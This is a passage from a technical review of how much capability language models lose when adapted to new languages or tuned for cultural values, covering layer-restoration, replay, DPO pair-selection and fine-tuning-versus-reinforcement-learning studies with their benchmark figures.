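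Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, found that the damage to reading comprehension was in the network's middle layers. They trained Gemma 3 4B on 32 languages at once, and its reading comprehension fell by between 6.6 and 12.3 points, depending on the language family. English was one of the 32 languages, and as with Basque, better text prediction did not bring better question answering. The model's perplexity on English text improved slightly, from 11.91 to 11.51, but its English reading score fell from 81.3% to 67.4%.

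The researchers then put the original weights back in six of the model's 34 layers at a time. Restoring layers 10 to 15 (counting from 0) recovered 5.9 points of reading comprehension, well over half of the average loss, but lowered translation quality by 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. Restoring layers 27 to 32, near the output, lowered translation quality by 18.5 points and barely affected reading. The changes in the middle layers had evidently improved translation while harming reading comprehension, so a developer can't undo them without making translation worse.

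**Layers near the input and output.** In *Disentangling Continued Pre-Training*, Tran, Tran and colleagues (2026) studied several model sizes, scripts and language families and found that language training largely preserves a core of layers that solve tasks, which they call a "semantic hub". Most of the adaptation is in the layers near the input and output, which connect this core to the words of a particular language. Swapping half of the parameters between an original model and its adapted version reduced performance by only 0.3%.

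Other work supports this account. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (2026), fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on other languages changed the bottom and top layers most, while safety tuning changed the middle layers most. *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (2026) followed models that learned English first and then German or Finnish, and compared their internal representations of English sentences before and after they began learning the second language. On a similarity measure where 1 means that the representations still point in the same direction, the transformer layers stayed between 0.76 and 0.87, but the embedding layer was close to zero after one pass through the new language's training data.

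### Where the accounts conflict

All of this work points to large changes in the layers near the network's input and output, where the model reads and produces particular words. Researchers disagree about whether those changes cause the model to lose abilities.

Tran and colleagues found the middle layers largely intact, while Ahuja and Blevins found them to be the main source of lost comprehension. These results seem to conflict, perhaps because the layers that change most aren't necessarily the ones where change does the most harm. The training recipe probably matters too. Ahuja and Blevins also trained a separate Gemma model for each language family, and those models kept almost all their reading comprehension, averaging 69.6% compared with 69.9% before. They were trained with less than half the learning rate, a fifth of the text per model and fewer steps. The middle layers may therefore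 be damaged only by heavier training, though nobody has isolated which of these differences was responsible.

The output-embedding account is harder to reconcile with the success of Source-Shielded Updates. Yamaguchi and colleagues left all the embeddings free to change and still avoided more than four fifths of the loss by freezing weights inside the layers. Freezing those weights shouldn't have worked so well if the embeddings of absent tokens caused most of the loss. Those embeddings also can't easily explain the collapse in the Basque experiment, because the pattern test used numbers and Latin letters, both of which are common in Basque text.

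The most likely explanation is that the researchers measured different things. Han and colleagues measured the loss, which rises when the model gives the right word a lower probability. A test score changes only if the model gives a different answer. If training made every English word less likely by the same proportion, the loss on English text would rise a great deal, but the model might still pick the same English word. Damage to the layers could do the opposite, barely changing how well the model predicts ordinary text but ruining its ability to follow instructions. It would be useful to run both protections on one model and report both measures.

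Ahuja and Blevins recovered much of the lost comprehension by restoring layers after training. Han and colleagues tried to correct the drifted output embeddings after training, but this reversed less than 5% of the forgetting, because the same weights by then also contained adjustments that compensated for the drift. The embeddings apparently have to be protected during training.

### How the recipe changes the cost

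National projects rarely train on local text alone, so the worst laboratory results overstate what a careful project would lose. But real projects have lost a great deal too:

| Localized model | Starting model | English-language test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriqueLlama 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | average of several tests | 68.1 | 60.6 |
| AfriqueGemma 12B | Gemma 3 12B | average of several tests | 76.9 | 71.2 |
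| AfriqueQwen 8B | Qwen 3 8B | average of several tests | 78.1 | 78.7 |
| ChatPULI (Hungarian) | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | GSM8K | 75.3 | 46.4 |
| PULI Trio-Q Chat (Hungarian) | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | GSM8K | 88.6 | 82.6 |
| Racka (Hungarian) | Qwen3 4B | GSM8K | 94.3 | 67.8 |

The African models come from *AfriqueLLM* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which trained every starting model on the same mixture of about 25 billion tokens covering 20 African languages. The relative change in English ranged from a loss of 11.0% for Llama to a gain of 0.8% for Qwen 3 8B, even though Qwen 3 had the least prior exposure to African languages and gained the most in them. Yu and colleagues think Qwen's stronger general abilities helped, but they haven't shown why it forgot less. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because the larger Qwen 3 14B lost 4.1%.

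English made up only about 4% of that mixture, much less than in many other projects. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) used 40% English for its Hebrew models, and *BYOL* (2026) used equal amounts of local text, English, and English translated into the local language for Chichewa and Māori. A high share of English doesn't seem to be essential in every case, but there is no established safe minimum either. Ahuja and Blevins's joint model had about 3% English in its training text and lost 14 points of English reading comprehension.

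The rest of the training mixture also matters. When Yu and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on ordinary text alone, its score for school mathematics in African languages fell from 24.1% to 23.8%. With about a billion tokens each of code and mathematics, and a smaller amount of translated material, the score rose to 30.9%.

A fixed share of replay may be the wrong approach, since a model forgets some things faster than others and at different points in training. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026) track which sources the model is forgetting and replay more text from them. Their method matched or beat fixed mixtures tuned in advance. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports small experiments in which models learned new tasks without forgetting old ones, as long as the loss still included past data. The amount of forgetting also depended on the model's capacity, the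 size of the dataset and the learning rates.

*Made in Hungary* (Osváth, Molnár and colleagues, 2026) tested the Hungarian models for forgetting because their developers had not. Racka's developers used LoRA, expecting it to protect the starting model's knowledge, but Racka scored 26 points lower than its starting model on GSM8K, a school-level mathematics test, and 62 points lower on a programming test. It even scored almost 16 points lower on average across five tests translated into Hungarian.

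Racka's losses probably reflect a lack of fine-tuning as well as forgetting. Qwen3 4B had already been tuned extensively for conversation and reasoning, while Racka's developers left fine-tuning for later. In PULI Trio-Q, fine-tuning more than reversed the loss from continued pretraining. Its starting model scored 48.5% on a Hungarian version of MMLU. After continued pretraining, the score fell to 4.7%, which is far below chance, so the model was probably failing to give usable answers at all. After fine-tuning, the score rose to 59.6%.

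After fine-tuning, PULI Trio-Q was only 6 points below its starting model on GSM8K, but its programming score was still 37.7%, down from 71.2%. Language adaptation can clearly do serious damage that fine-tuning doesn't fully repair. But Qwen 3 8B learned 20 African languages and kept its English, so developers can reduce this risk, and governments shouldn't treat the damage as an unavoidable part of localization.

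## How much capability does value tuning on small datasets cost?

Value tuning usually lowers a model's scores on general tests by zero to about five points, which is less than many of the losses from language adaptation. But in a few experiments with a few hundred training examples, scores fell by 25 or 30 points. In some of these, most of the models' answers were no longer in a format that could be scored, so the models forgot less than the drop suggests.

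### Tuning on survey ratings

Nie and colleagues' experiment with Schwartz's ten values is a good example of tuning that takes little compute. They trained ten versions each of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B, a model from the United Arab Emirates, with one version to weaken each value. Each version went through its training examples up to ten times, and training stopped early if progress stalled. They used LoRA with a high rank of 256 and a learning rate of 0.0001. Training one version took about three hours on a single A100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip.

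They then compared the original models with the average of the ten tuned versions:

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 7B | 68.10 | 65.85 | 80.44 | 80.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.44 | 67.12 | 77.79 | 75.75 |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.98 | 71.56 | 88.55 | 87.22 |

These losses are small but probably real. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so Qwen's drop of 1.42 points means roughly 200 more wrong answers. The ability that suffers most varies between models, with no obvious pattern. Falcon lost more general knowledge than the others and almost no mathematics, while Llama lost more mathematics than general knowledge.

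One of the ten versions could have done much worse than the other nine without the averages showing it. The scoring of GSM8K was also lenient, since any answer with the right final number counted, regardless of format. And part of the 1.42-point loss may come from training a model to answer thousands of questions with a single digit, rather than from the values it was trained on. Nie and colleagues trained a control version on the same prompts without changing any ratings, but their table compares the tuned versions only with the original models.

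### From ratings to moral judgements

On value descriptions that the models had not seen, training lowered the rating of the weakened value by 2.26 to 2.57 points on the six-point scale and changed the ratings of the other nine values by 0.18 to 0.56 points on average.

To test whether the change went beyond survey answers, Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one post, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. A person who cares a lot about security would side with the poster, while one who cares little would side with the friend. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value at stake and the expected verdicts. Two people checked 290 of the labels and found most reasonable.

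The measure of change is

$$PG = \sum_i w_i\,\big(p_i^{\text{tuned}} - p_i^{\text{control}}\big)$$

where p_i is the probability a model gives to each of three verdicts (in the wrong, not in the wrong, neutral). The weight w_i is 1 for the verdict expected from someone who cares little about the value, −1 for the verdict expected from someone who cares a lot, and 0.5 for the remaining one. If tuning moves ten percentage points of probability from "not in the wrong" to "in the wrong" in the loan case, PG is 0.1 + 0.1, or 20%.

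The average gain was 18.50% for Qwen, 10.58% for Llama and 5.08% for Falcon. Even Qwen's average equals only about nine percentage points of probability moving from one verdict to its opposite, so the tuned models would still give many of the same verdicts. Individual gains varied widely, though, from 60.66% for weakening security in Qwen to 3.48% for weakening benevolence in Falcon.

Conformity didn't transfer at all. Its survey ratings fell by 1.88 points in Llama, 2.32 in Falcon and 3.13 in Qwen, but the moral judgements of all three models moved slightly in the wrong direction. Nie and colleagues suspected that the wording was the cause. Almost three quarters of their descriptions of conformity used words such as "follow", "obey" and "respect", and only a fifth used words for action, such as "choose" or "support". When GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions in more active terms, the gains became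 positive in all three models, at 2.03% to 3.55%. Rewriting the descriptions of other values in terms of restraint had the opposite effect, and for universalism in Qwen the gain fell from 14.55% to −11.76%.

Wording is therefore part of the explanation, but conformity still gained little after the rewrite. This matters for national projects, because respect for elders, custom and public order are naturally described as rules. Most projects would also want to strengthen such values, which was harder. When the researchers trained models to give a value the highest rating instead of the lowest, the average shift was 2.11% for Qwen, 3.61% for Llama and close to zero for Falcon. The models already rated most values highly, so there was little room to raise them.

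A change in values can look like a loss of ability. Nie and colleagues also had the models play text-based adventure games where the aim is to complete achievements and collect points. Training the models to value achievement less lowered the average game score of all three, by between 3.08 and 9.55 points. Someone using the games to test ability would count this drop as lost capability, but it is at least partly the change the training aimed for.

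### Other cheap cases

R1 1776 is the best-known example of this kind of tuning on a very large model. Perplexity, a US search company, released it in 2025 as a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that no longer avoids subjects censored in China. Experts listed about 300 such topics, and Perplexity trained the model on about 40,000 prompts. In Perplexity's own tests, R1 1776 reasoned about as well as the original. The training was mainly meant to stop the model from refusing or deflecting questions, which may require less change than giving it new views on marriage or religion.

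Kim and Lee (2026), in *MAPES*, tuned four models with 3 to 8 billion weights for four values at once: following instructions, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. They assigned each of about 22,000 preference pairs to the value that best explained the preference. They then trained a separate set of LoRA weights for each value, merged the four sets, and trained the merged model further. They found no large loss on GSM8K or on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The two smallest models stayed within about a point of their original GSM8K scores, and the 7B and 8B models improved. Part of one large gain came from better-formatted answers. Bhatia and colleagues, who studied how values drift during training, found no benchmark loss either.

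Hardly any government would dispute those four values, so MAPES is better evidence about tuning several values at once than about tuning contested opinions. But one of its intermediate results is relevant to the cases where value tuning reduced capability. Just after the merge, before the last round of training, Qwen2.5 7B had almost stopped producing usable answers. Its win rate on a test of open-ended requests fell from 29.80% to 0.30%, and its score for following instructions fell from 39.74% to 19.96%.

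The same merged model still scored above the original on every test that only required it to assign the highest probability to the best of several given answers. A round of ordinary DPO then brought the win rate back to 24.90% and the instruction score to 34.01%, so most of the underlying ability had survived the merge.

### Cultural adapters that seemed to forget everything

*From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports some of the largest losses from cultural tuning. The researchers trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of ten cultures, including Arab, Korean and Turkish. They drew training data from World Values Survey questions and answers on moral and social attitudes, a Wikipedia article on each culture, and short scenarios about local norms from a dataset called NormAd. In one British scenario, Elena texts a friend before visiting and takes care not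 to overstay, and the question is whether this is acceptable.

They gave the adapted models MMLU, most of which has little to do with culture. These are the average scores for the ten adapters:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 42.78 | 45.31 | 68.32 |
| Wikipedia | 26.33 | 8.23 | 58.32 |
| Norm scenarios | 19.63 | 8.07 | 65.57 |
| Survey and Wikipedia | 49.02 | 47.05 | 68.22 |
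| Survey and norm scenarios | 50.43 | 55.19 | 67.51 |
| All three | 52.61 | 64.94 | 67.33 |

Llama scored 45.38 before this training. Training on survey data alone lowered its score by 2.6 points and training on norm scenarios alone lowered it by almost 26, but training on both raised it by 5. Survey questions about family and religion are unlikely to have restored lost knowledge of chemistry and law, so the scenarios probably didn't destroy that knowledge.

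The likely explanation is that the models stopped answering in the required form. The scoring program looked for the heading "Answer" followed by a letter from A to D, and recorded the answer as "A" if it found none. After training on norm scenarios alone, Llama gave no readable answer to 72.3% of the questions and Gemma to 82.7%. Qwen, which lost much less, gave no readable answer to 10.1%. When the training data also included survey data, the rate was zero for all three.

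The training formats fit this explanation. Each survey example had a question followed by an "Answer" heading, which the scoring program needed. The norm scenarios had headings such as "Background", "Story" and "Explanation", but no "Answer". The norm datasets were also tiny, with 27 scenarios for Korean and 239 for Arabic. With 32 examples per update and six passes through the data, the Korean adapter had only about six updates. Six updates could easily teach a model a new layout, but they seem unlikely to erase most of what it knew.

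A rough calculation shows how much of Llama's loss the unreadable answers could explain. The scores are F1 scores, which for each letter are

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

TP is the number of times the model correctly chose that letter, FP the number of times it chose the letter wrongly, and FN the number of times the letter was correct but the model didn't choose it. Suppose the overall score is the average over the four letters and each letter is correct equally often. If every answer is recorded as "A", the model gets 0.4 for that letter and 0 for the others, an average of 10%.

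Suppose that 72.3% of Llama's answers were unreadable and the rest were as good as before. If every adapter had the same share of unreadable answers, the average score would be about 25. If some adapters gave only unreadable answers and the others were unaffected, it would be about 20. The actual score was 19.63, so the format alone could account for nearly all of the fall.

Gemma fits less well because its score of 8.07 is lower than it would get if every answer were recorded as "A", so something else must also have gone wrong in the model or the scoring. The paper's caption describes the unreadable rates for norm scenarios alone as "purposely inflated" without explaining how, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. But Adilazuarda and colleagues say weaker instruction-following likely caused the low MMLU scores. The same Llama adapters also gave readable answers to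 88% of the items in an offensive-language detection test, where they outscored the original model by more than 8 points.

The baseline score of 45.38 also looks too low. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 68.78 on MMLU, 23 points higher, when Kim, Lian and colleagues tested it for *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026). The scores aren't directly comparable, because F1 differs from plain accuracy and Adilazuarda and colleagues ran the model in a compressed form. Still, a gap that large suggests that the model was losing points to the test's format before value tuning, which would explain how training on social attitudes could raise its general knowledge score.

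Scores can also be misleading when the answers are readable. When the researchers trained the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on survey data alone, all its MMLU answers were readable, but the scores ranged from 19.74 for the Turkish adapter to 48.67 for the Bengali one. It seems unlikely that Turkish opinions would damage a model's knowledge of subjects like biology while Bengali opinions improved it. Random guessing would score about 25, so the Turkish adapter may have learned to favour certain answer letters.

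### A real loss and a false one

Format doesn't explain every large loss. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) reports one that was mostly genuine, in DPO training of the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5. The subject was company filings rather than values, but the scale was similar to a small value-tuning project, with 549 preference pairs and LoRA weights equal to 0.034% of the model's size. Yuan repeated the training eight times with different random seeds and tested three skills on 160 items each.

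The model's accuracy at extracting a company's stock symbol, a section number and a date from a passage hardly changed, going from 97.50% to 96.95%. Its accuracy at writing a structured request to a search tool fell from 98.75% to 95.23%. The largest drop was in labeling queries with one of five categories, where accuracy fell from 93.75% to 63.59%, and results across the eight runs ranged from 48.75% to 76.88%.

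Part of this was again due to format. Midway through training, the model gave almost 20% of the queries an invalid label, often one it had made up from the query, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2". By the end, that share had dropped to 10.6%. Meanwhile, the share given a valid but wrong label, which more lenient scoring would still mark wrong, rose to 25.8%.

After only 20 updates, or 160 pairs, accuracy on the sorting task had already fallen by 8.6 points. A developer would not have avoided this loss by using very little data.

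The false loss was in the extraction task and came from a change in answer format. By halfway through training, the model had started to write "Item 1" where the answer key had "1", or the other way round, and these answers were marked wrong. Average accuracy over the eight runs therefore appeared to have fallen to 61.6%, but it was 98.8% when the scoring treated the two formats as the same. In the first run, this correction turned 69 of the 72 apparent errors into right answers.

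A small test can easily miss a loss, so a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't show that a skill was preserved. Yuan therefore decided in advance to count a skill as preserved only if the 90% confidence intervals for the change lay entirely within five points of zero. Extraction met this criterion, with an interval of −2.07 to +0.98 across the runs. The search-tool task did not, even though its average loss was only 3.52 points, because one of its two intervals extended to −5.31.

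It isn't clear why sorting suffered so much more than extraction. Yuan used a form of DPO that averages log-probabilities over the tokens of each answer. With ℓ_θ(y) for that average in the new model and ℓ_ref(y) for the same average in the reference model, the margin between the two answers is

$$m = \beta\Big[\big(\ell_\theta(y_w)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\big) - \big(\ell_\theta(y_l)-\ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

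With β at 0.5, the margin grew to about 7, which is a difference of 14 in log-probability per token. At least 96% of that difference came from the rejected answers becoming less likely, by a factor of roughly a million per token. The preferred answers stayed about as likely as before, probably because an extra term in the loss rewarded this. More than two thirds of the pairs matched a long analytical answer with a shorter, vaguer one, so performance on a task that calls for a single label may have been especially likely to suffer. Yuan treats this as a hypothesis, since three tasks are too few to test it.

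### Which preference pairs do the most damage

Kim and colleagues addressed forgetting with BALIGN, a method that selects the least harmful preference pairs before training. They used DPO to train all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on a dataset of about 43,000 helpfulness pairs and a similar number of harmlessness pairs. They measured forgetting as the drop in average score across five tests covering general knowledge, instruction-following, science reasoning, programming and mathematics.

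When trained on the whole dataset, Llama lost 5.35 points from training for helpfulness and 5.42 from training for harmlessness, while Qwen lost 2.31 and 1.49. Llama's losses from helpfulness training were again concentrated in instruction following, where its score fell from 80.55 to 70.68, and mathematics, where it fell from 84.91 to 76.27. Its MMLU score fell only from 68.78 to 66.22.

To find the harmful pairs, the researchers calculated how strongly the original model already favoured one of the two answers:

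$$g = \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(y_l)$$

Here too, ℓ_ref(y) is the average log-probability per token that the original model gives to an answer. The gap is the preferred answer's ℓ_ref minus the rejected answer's, so it is large and positive if the original model already strongly favoured the preferred answer, and large and negative if it strongly favoured the rejected one. Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs into five equal groups by the size of this gap, giving positive gaps three times the weight of negative ones, and trained a separate Llama on each group. They did the same with the difference in length between the two answers.

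| Group of pairs | Likelihood gap: points forgotten | Likelihood gap: alignment gained | Length gap: points forgotten | Length gap: alignment gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gap | 0.08 | 3.33 | 0.38 | 3.20 |
| Second | 0.37 | 3.46 | 0.82 | 2.95 |
| Third | 0.52 | 4.02 | 1.77 | 2.26 |
| Fourth | 0.84 | 3.33 | 1.35 | 3.20 |
| Largest gap | 3.48 | 1.75 | 2.19 | 3.12 |

Alignment here is the share of new pairs for which the model assigns the preferred answer a higher likelihood. Training on the pairs with the largest likelihood gap caused over 40 times as much forgetting as training on those with the smallest, and produced about half as much learning.

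DPO measures only change from the reference model, so at the start of training, pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin count as much as any others. Training on these pairs widens the margin further, which changes the weights but teaches the model almost nothing. If the model strongly prefers the rejected answer, it does have something to learn, but training has to reverse that preference.

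Answer length matters because ordinary DPO sums the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. Suppose the preferred answer has 300 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The preferred answer's total rises by 3 and the rejected answer's by 1, so the margin grows by 2 even though the model has learned nothing about which answer is better. Pairs like this make the updates larger without adding information.

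Kim and colleagues also scored each pair by how much vocabulary it shared with general test material. The overlap barely affected forgetting, but the model learned less than half as much from the pairs with the most overlap as from those with the least. The final method combines all three scores and keeps the safest 5% of pairs, about 2,200 for helpfulness. Llama then lost only 0.86 points for helpfulness and 0.93 for harmlessness, and in both cases gained more alignment than it did from the full dataset.

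Most of that reduction in capability loss came from using less data. With a random 5% of the pairs, Llama lost 2.09 points for helpfulness and 1.08 for harmlessness, and still got more than 80% of the full dataset's alignment gain. Qwen got well under 60% of the gain from its random subsets, so choosing the pairs carefully mattered more for Qwen.

A national project would probably do better to write pairs whose two answers are about equally long and equally likely under the starting model. Pairs that set a careful local answer against an obviously wrong or curt foreign one are probably the most harmful kind, even though they are easy to write and seem instructive. Nobody has yet repeated the experiment with pairs about contested values.

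### What separates the cheap cases from the costly ones

The number of examples explains very little on its own:

| Study | Training data | Passes | Learning rate | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | 16,000 ratings | up to 10 | 0.0001 | −0.2 to −2.3 |
| Adilazuarda and colleagues (Llama) | 27 to 239 norm scenarios per culture | 6 | 0.0002 | −25.8 |
| Adilazuarda and colleagues (Llama) | the same, with survey data | 6 | 0.0002 | +5.1 |
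| Yuan | 549 pairs | about 2.6 | 0.00005 | −0.6 to −30.2 |
| Kim and colleagues (Llama) | about 43,000 pairs | 3 | 0.000005 | −5.4 |
| Kim and colleagues (Llama) | about 2,200 random pairs | 3 | 0.000005 | −1.1 to −2.1 |

Kim and colleagues found less forgetting when they trained on smaller random subsets of the same dataset. This relationship does not hold across datasets. The norm scenarios were the smallest sets but produced one of the two largest drops in capability, while Nie and colleagues used far more examples with very little loss.

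Passes and learning rate don't explain the contrast either. Nie and colleagues allowed more passes than Adilazuarda and colleagues, at half the learning rate. Adilazuarda and colleagues used the same settings for the adapters that scored 19.63 and those that scored 50.43, and changed only the data. More passes or a higher learning rate may well make a bad dataset more harmful, since six passes over 27 scenarios leave a model little else to learn from. The learning rates in the table aren't directly comparable, because Kim and colleagues trained all the weights, which normally requires a much lower rate than LoRA does.

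The form of the training answers explains more. Survey ratings teach a model to give a short answer from a fixed list, which is much the same as what MMLU requires. Norm scenarios teach it to write in a layout that the test's scoring can't parse. Yuan's long analytical answers may have caused a similar problem on a task that needs a single label. It also helped that most of Nie and colleagues' examples repeated the original model's own ratings, which left little for training to change except the target value.

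Mixing varied examples into the training data is an easy way to protect a model's general abilities. In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of about 150,000 examples for 40 values that a majority endorsed in a survey of 205 Sri Lankans. Before training, they added 50,000 general instructions in Sinhala so that the models wouldn't learn only to explain values. Two Qwen models became better at judging value-related questions and gave fewer invalid answers. Aya Expanse, a multilingual model from Cohere, did not benefit in the same way from the same recipe, so even a sensible mixture needs to be tested on the model being tuned.

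Results from such tests should list unreadable answers separately from wrong ones. If most of the loss comes from unreadable answers, training on a few thousand ordinary instructions may repair it, and there is no reason to drop the value data.

These studies provide much less evidence about large models. Apart from R1 1776, which has 671 billion weights, all the models had between 3 and 9 billion. Harmon and colleagues found slightly less forgetting in larger models, but their experiments weren't about values. Differences between families of similar size are also large enough to hide any trend with size. Llama lost more than twice as much as Qwen when tuned on the same helpfulness pairs, and norm scenarios that severely lowered the scores of Llama and Gemma had very little effect on Qwen's.

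Larger models also do longer tasks, and MMLU and GSM8K are poor predictors of performance on those. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will finish a 200-step task without an error in 82% of attempts. If value tuning lowers its reliability to 99.7% per step, a change that few short tests would detect, it will do so in only 55%. The skills that Yuan tested, choosing a category and calling a tool, are typical steps in such work, and one was badly damaged while the other was fine. A government that tunes a very large model for this kind of use would have to run its own tests for lost capability, because the published evidence at that size is little more than one company's tests of its own product.

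## What determines how much a model forgets, if not the amount of data?

How much a model forgets does not depend mainly on how much text it trains on. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes et al., 2024), a model forgot more from instruction tuning on 73 million tokens, repeated up to 16 times, than from continued pretraining on 20 billion. Value tuning datasets are often thousands of times smaller than those for language adaptation, but that doesn't guarantee that value tuning will cause little forgetting.

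They trained Llama 2 7B on either programming or mathematics. For continued pretraining they used raw Python code or mathematical web pages, and for instruction tuning they used questions with worked answers. They measured forgetting as the fall in the average score on three tests of common sense and school science. Versions that training had barely changed scored about 0.65. These are some of the scores after training all the weights on code:

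| Training on code | Tokens seen | Score on the retained tests |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 0.25 billion | 0.625 |
| Continued pretraining | 4 billion | 0.599 |
| Continued pretraining | 20 billion | 0.545 |
| Instruction tuning, 1 pass | 0.07 billion | 0.595 |
| Instruction tuning, 4 passes | 0.3 billion | 0.512 |
| Instruction tuning, 16 passes | 1.2 billion | 0.414 |

One pass through the questions and answers caused about as much forgetting as training on 4 billion tokens of raw code, which is 55 times as much text.

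### Repetition, learning rate and the kind of text

Repetition explains much of the final gap. Each pass trains the model on the same answers, and it can lower its loss further only by assigning higher probability to those exact words. The model's programming score had peaked by the eighth pass, but its score on the retained tests kept falling after that, from 0.446 to 0.414.

Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the first pass alone caused so much forgetting. The learning rate probably contributed. The best rate for instruction tuning on code was five times the one Biderman and colleagues used for continued pretraining. The number of updates matters too. If each of the 192 examples in a batch was one question with its answer, 16 passes of instruction tuning came to about 9,200 updates. Continued pretraining took about 7 billion tokens to make that many, and the model still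 scored 0.583 after 8 billion.

The mathematics runs allow a cleaner comparison because both kinds of training used the same learning rate. One pass of instruction tuning lowered the score to 0.598, while continued pretraining never lowered it below 0.613, so something about the text itself must matter.

The mathematical web pages caused the least forgetting of the four datasets, and they consist mostly of ordinary English sentences. Training on them repeats much of what the model had already learned, so the new data partly serve as replay. Variety in the data seems to help in a similar way. Biderman and colleagues also tuned the model on Tülu-v2-mix, a collection of about 326,000 conversations, science problems, programming tasks and other examples. The model scored 0.660 after two passes through the data, which is no loss, and 0.621 after six.

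The two specialized instruction sets were narrower, and OpenAI's models had written much of them, so Llama 2 was learning to reproduce text it would not have written itself. Several researchers now think this mismatch affects forgetting more than the amount of data does.

### Drift from the starting model

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, gives the standard formula for KL divergence, the usual measure of this drift:

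$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that two models give to the same output x, which can be a single token or a whole reply. The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero if the two models agree exactly, and large if P often produces outputs to which Q gives a very low probability. Swapping P and Q usually changes the result.

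Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, propose that this drift determines forgetting:

$$\text{forgetting} \approx f\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]\Big)$$

π₀ is the starting model, π is the trained model, and the average is over prompts x from the new task τ. In their fits, f is a quadratic curve. What makes the proposal surprising is that it uses only the new task. A developer could estimate how much chemistry a model had forgotten by comparing its old and new answers to questions about marriage.

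"RL's Razor" compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and gets a reward for correct ones. The study used both methods to train Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and using software tools, and to train a robot-control model on picking up a can. It trained dozens of models with different settings and tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere. Supervised fine-tuning could match the improvement only if the model lost much of its earlier ability.

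To test whether drift causes forgetting, the researchers needed more runs than large models allow, so they used a small image network. It first learned to label handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They then trained it further on only the digits, counting any even label as correct for an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many ways. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. Over roughly 500 runs per method, drift explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96). The size of the change in the weights explained only 34% to 58%, depending on how they measured it.

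The best evidence comes from an experiment that directly controlled how far the network drifted from its original predictions. The network was fine-tuned, with supervision, on the set of correct labels closest to those predictions, and it forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. So the harm from supervised fine-tuning depends on how far the training answers are from the model's own, and isn't inherent to the method.

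### Training on the model's own answers

Reinforcement learning tends to keep a model close to where it started. Suppose a model answers a prompt with A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and both A and B are acceptable. Reinforcement learning rewards A and B equally, so the model can stop giving C and end up with A at 62.5% and B at 37.5%. Its divergence from the starting model is log(1/0.8), or 0.22 nats. If a fine-tuning dataset contains only B, the model ends up giving B every time, and the divergence is log(1/0.3), or 1.20 nats. Both models always give acceptable answers, but the fine-tuned one has moved more than five times as far. If the dataset contained only an answer that the starting model gave once in a thousand tries, the divergence would be 6.9 nats.

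(These figures take P as the new model and Q as the old one. Shenfeld and colleagues used the opposite direction in their law, but in the image experiment the two fitted almost equally well, at 0.93 and 0.96.)

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning also pushes the model away from wrong answers. To test whether this protected old skills, Shenfeld and colleagues added two more methods. The first trained the model only on its own correct answers, without penalizing wrong ones, and caused as little forgetting as full reinforcement learning. The second was SimPO, the preference-tuning method Ng and colleagues used for SEA-LION, with good and bad answers from outside the model. It behaved like supervised fine-tuning. This is relevant to national projects, which usually collect or generate their preference pairs in advance.

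*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) found the same advantage in training on a model's own answers. The study trained Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion weights on following instructions, general knowledge, or Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Each training set had only 10,000 to 13,000 prompts, about the size of many value-tuning sets. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on another model's Countdown solutions raised its puzzle score by 25.5 points but lowered its average on other tasks by 36.4 points. Its win rate in a test of ordinary conversation fell from 41.6% to zero. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers, raised the puzzle score by 60.4 points, and the other scores improved slightly.

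Chen and colleagues explain this with a simulation in which a model's predictions have two peaks, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. Supervised fine-tuning penalizes the model wherever it assigns less probability than the target does. The quickest way to reduce that penalty is to stretch the predictions towards the target, taking probability from the old peak. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs, so it can move the new peak towards the target and leave the old one alone. When the simulated model had only one peak, reinforcement learning caused slightly more forgetting than fine-tuning did. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the target was far enough away.

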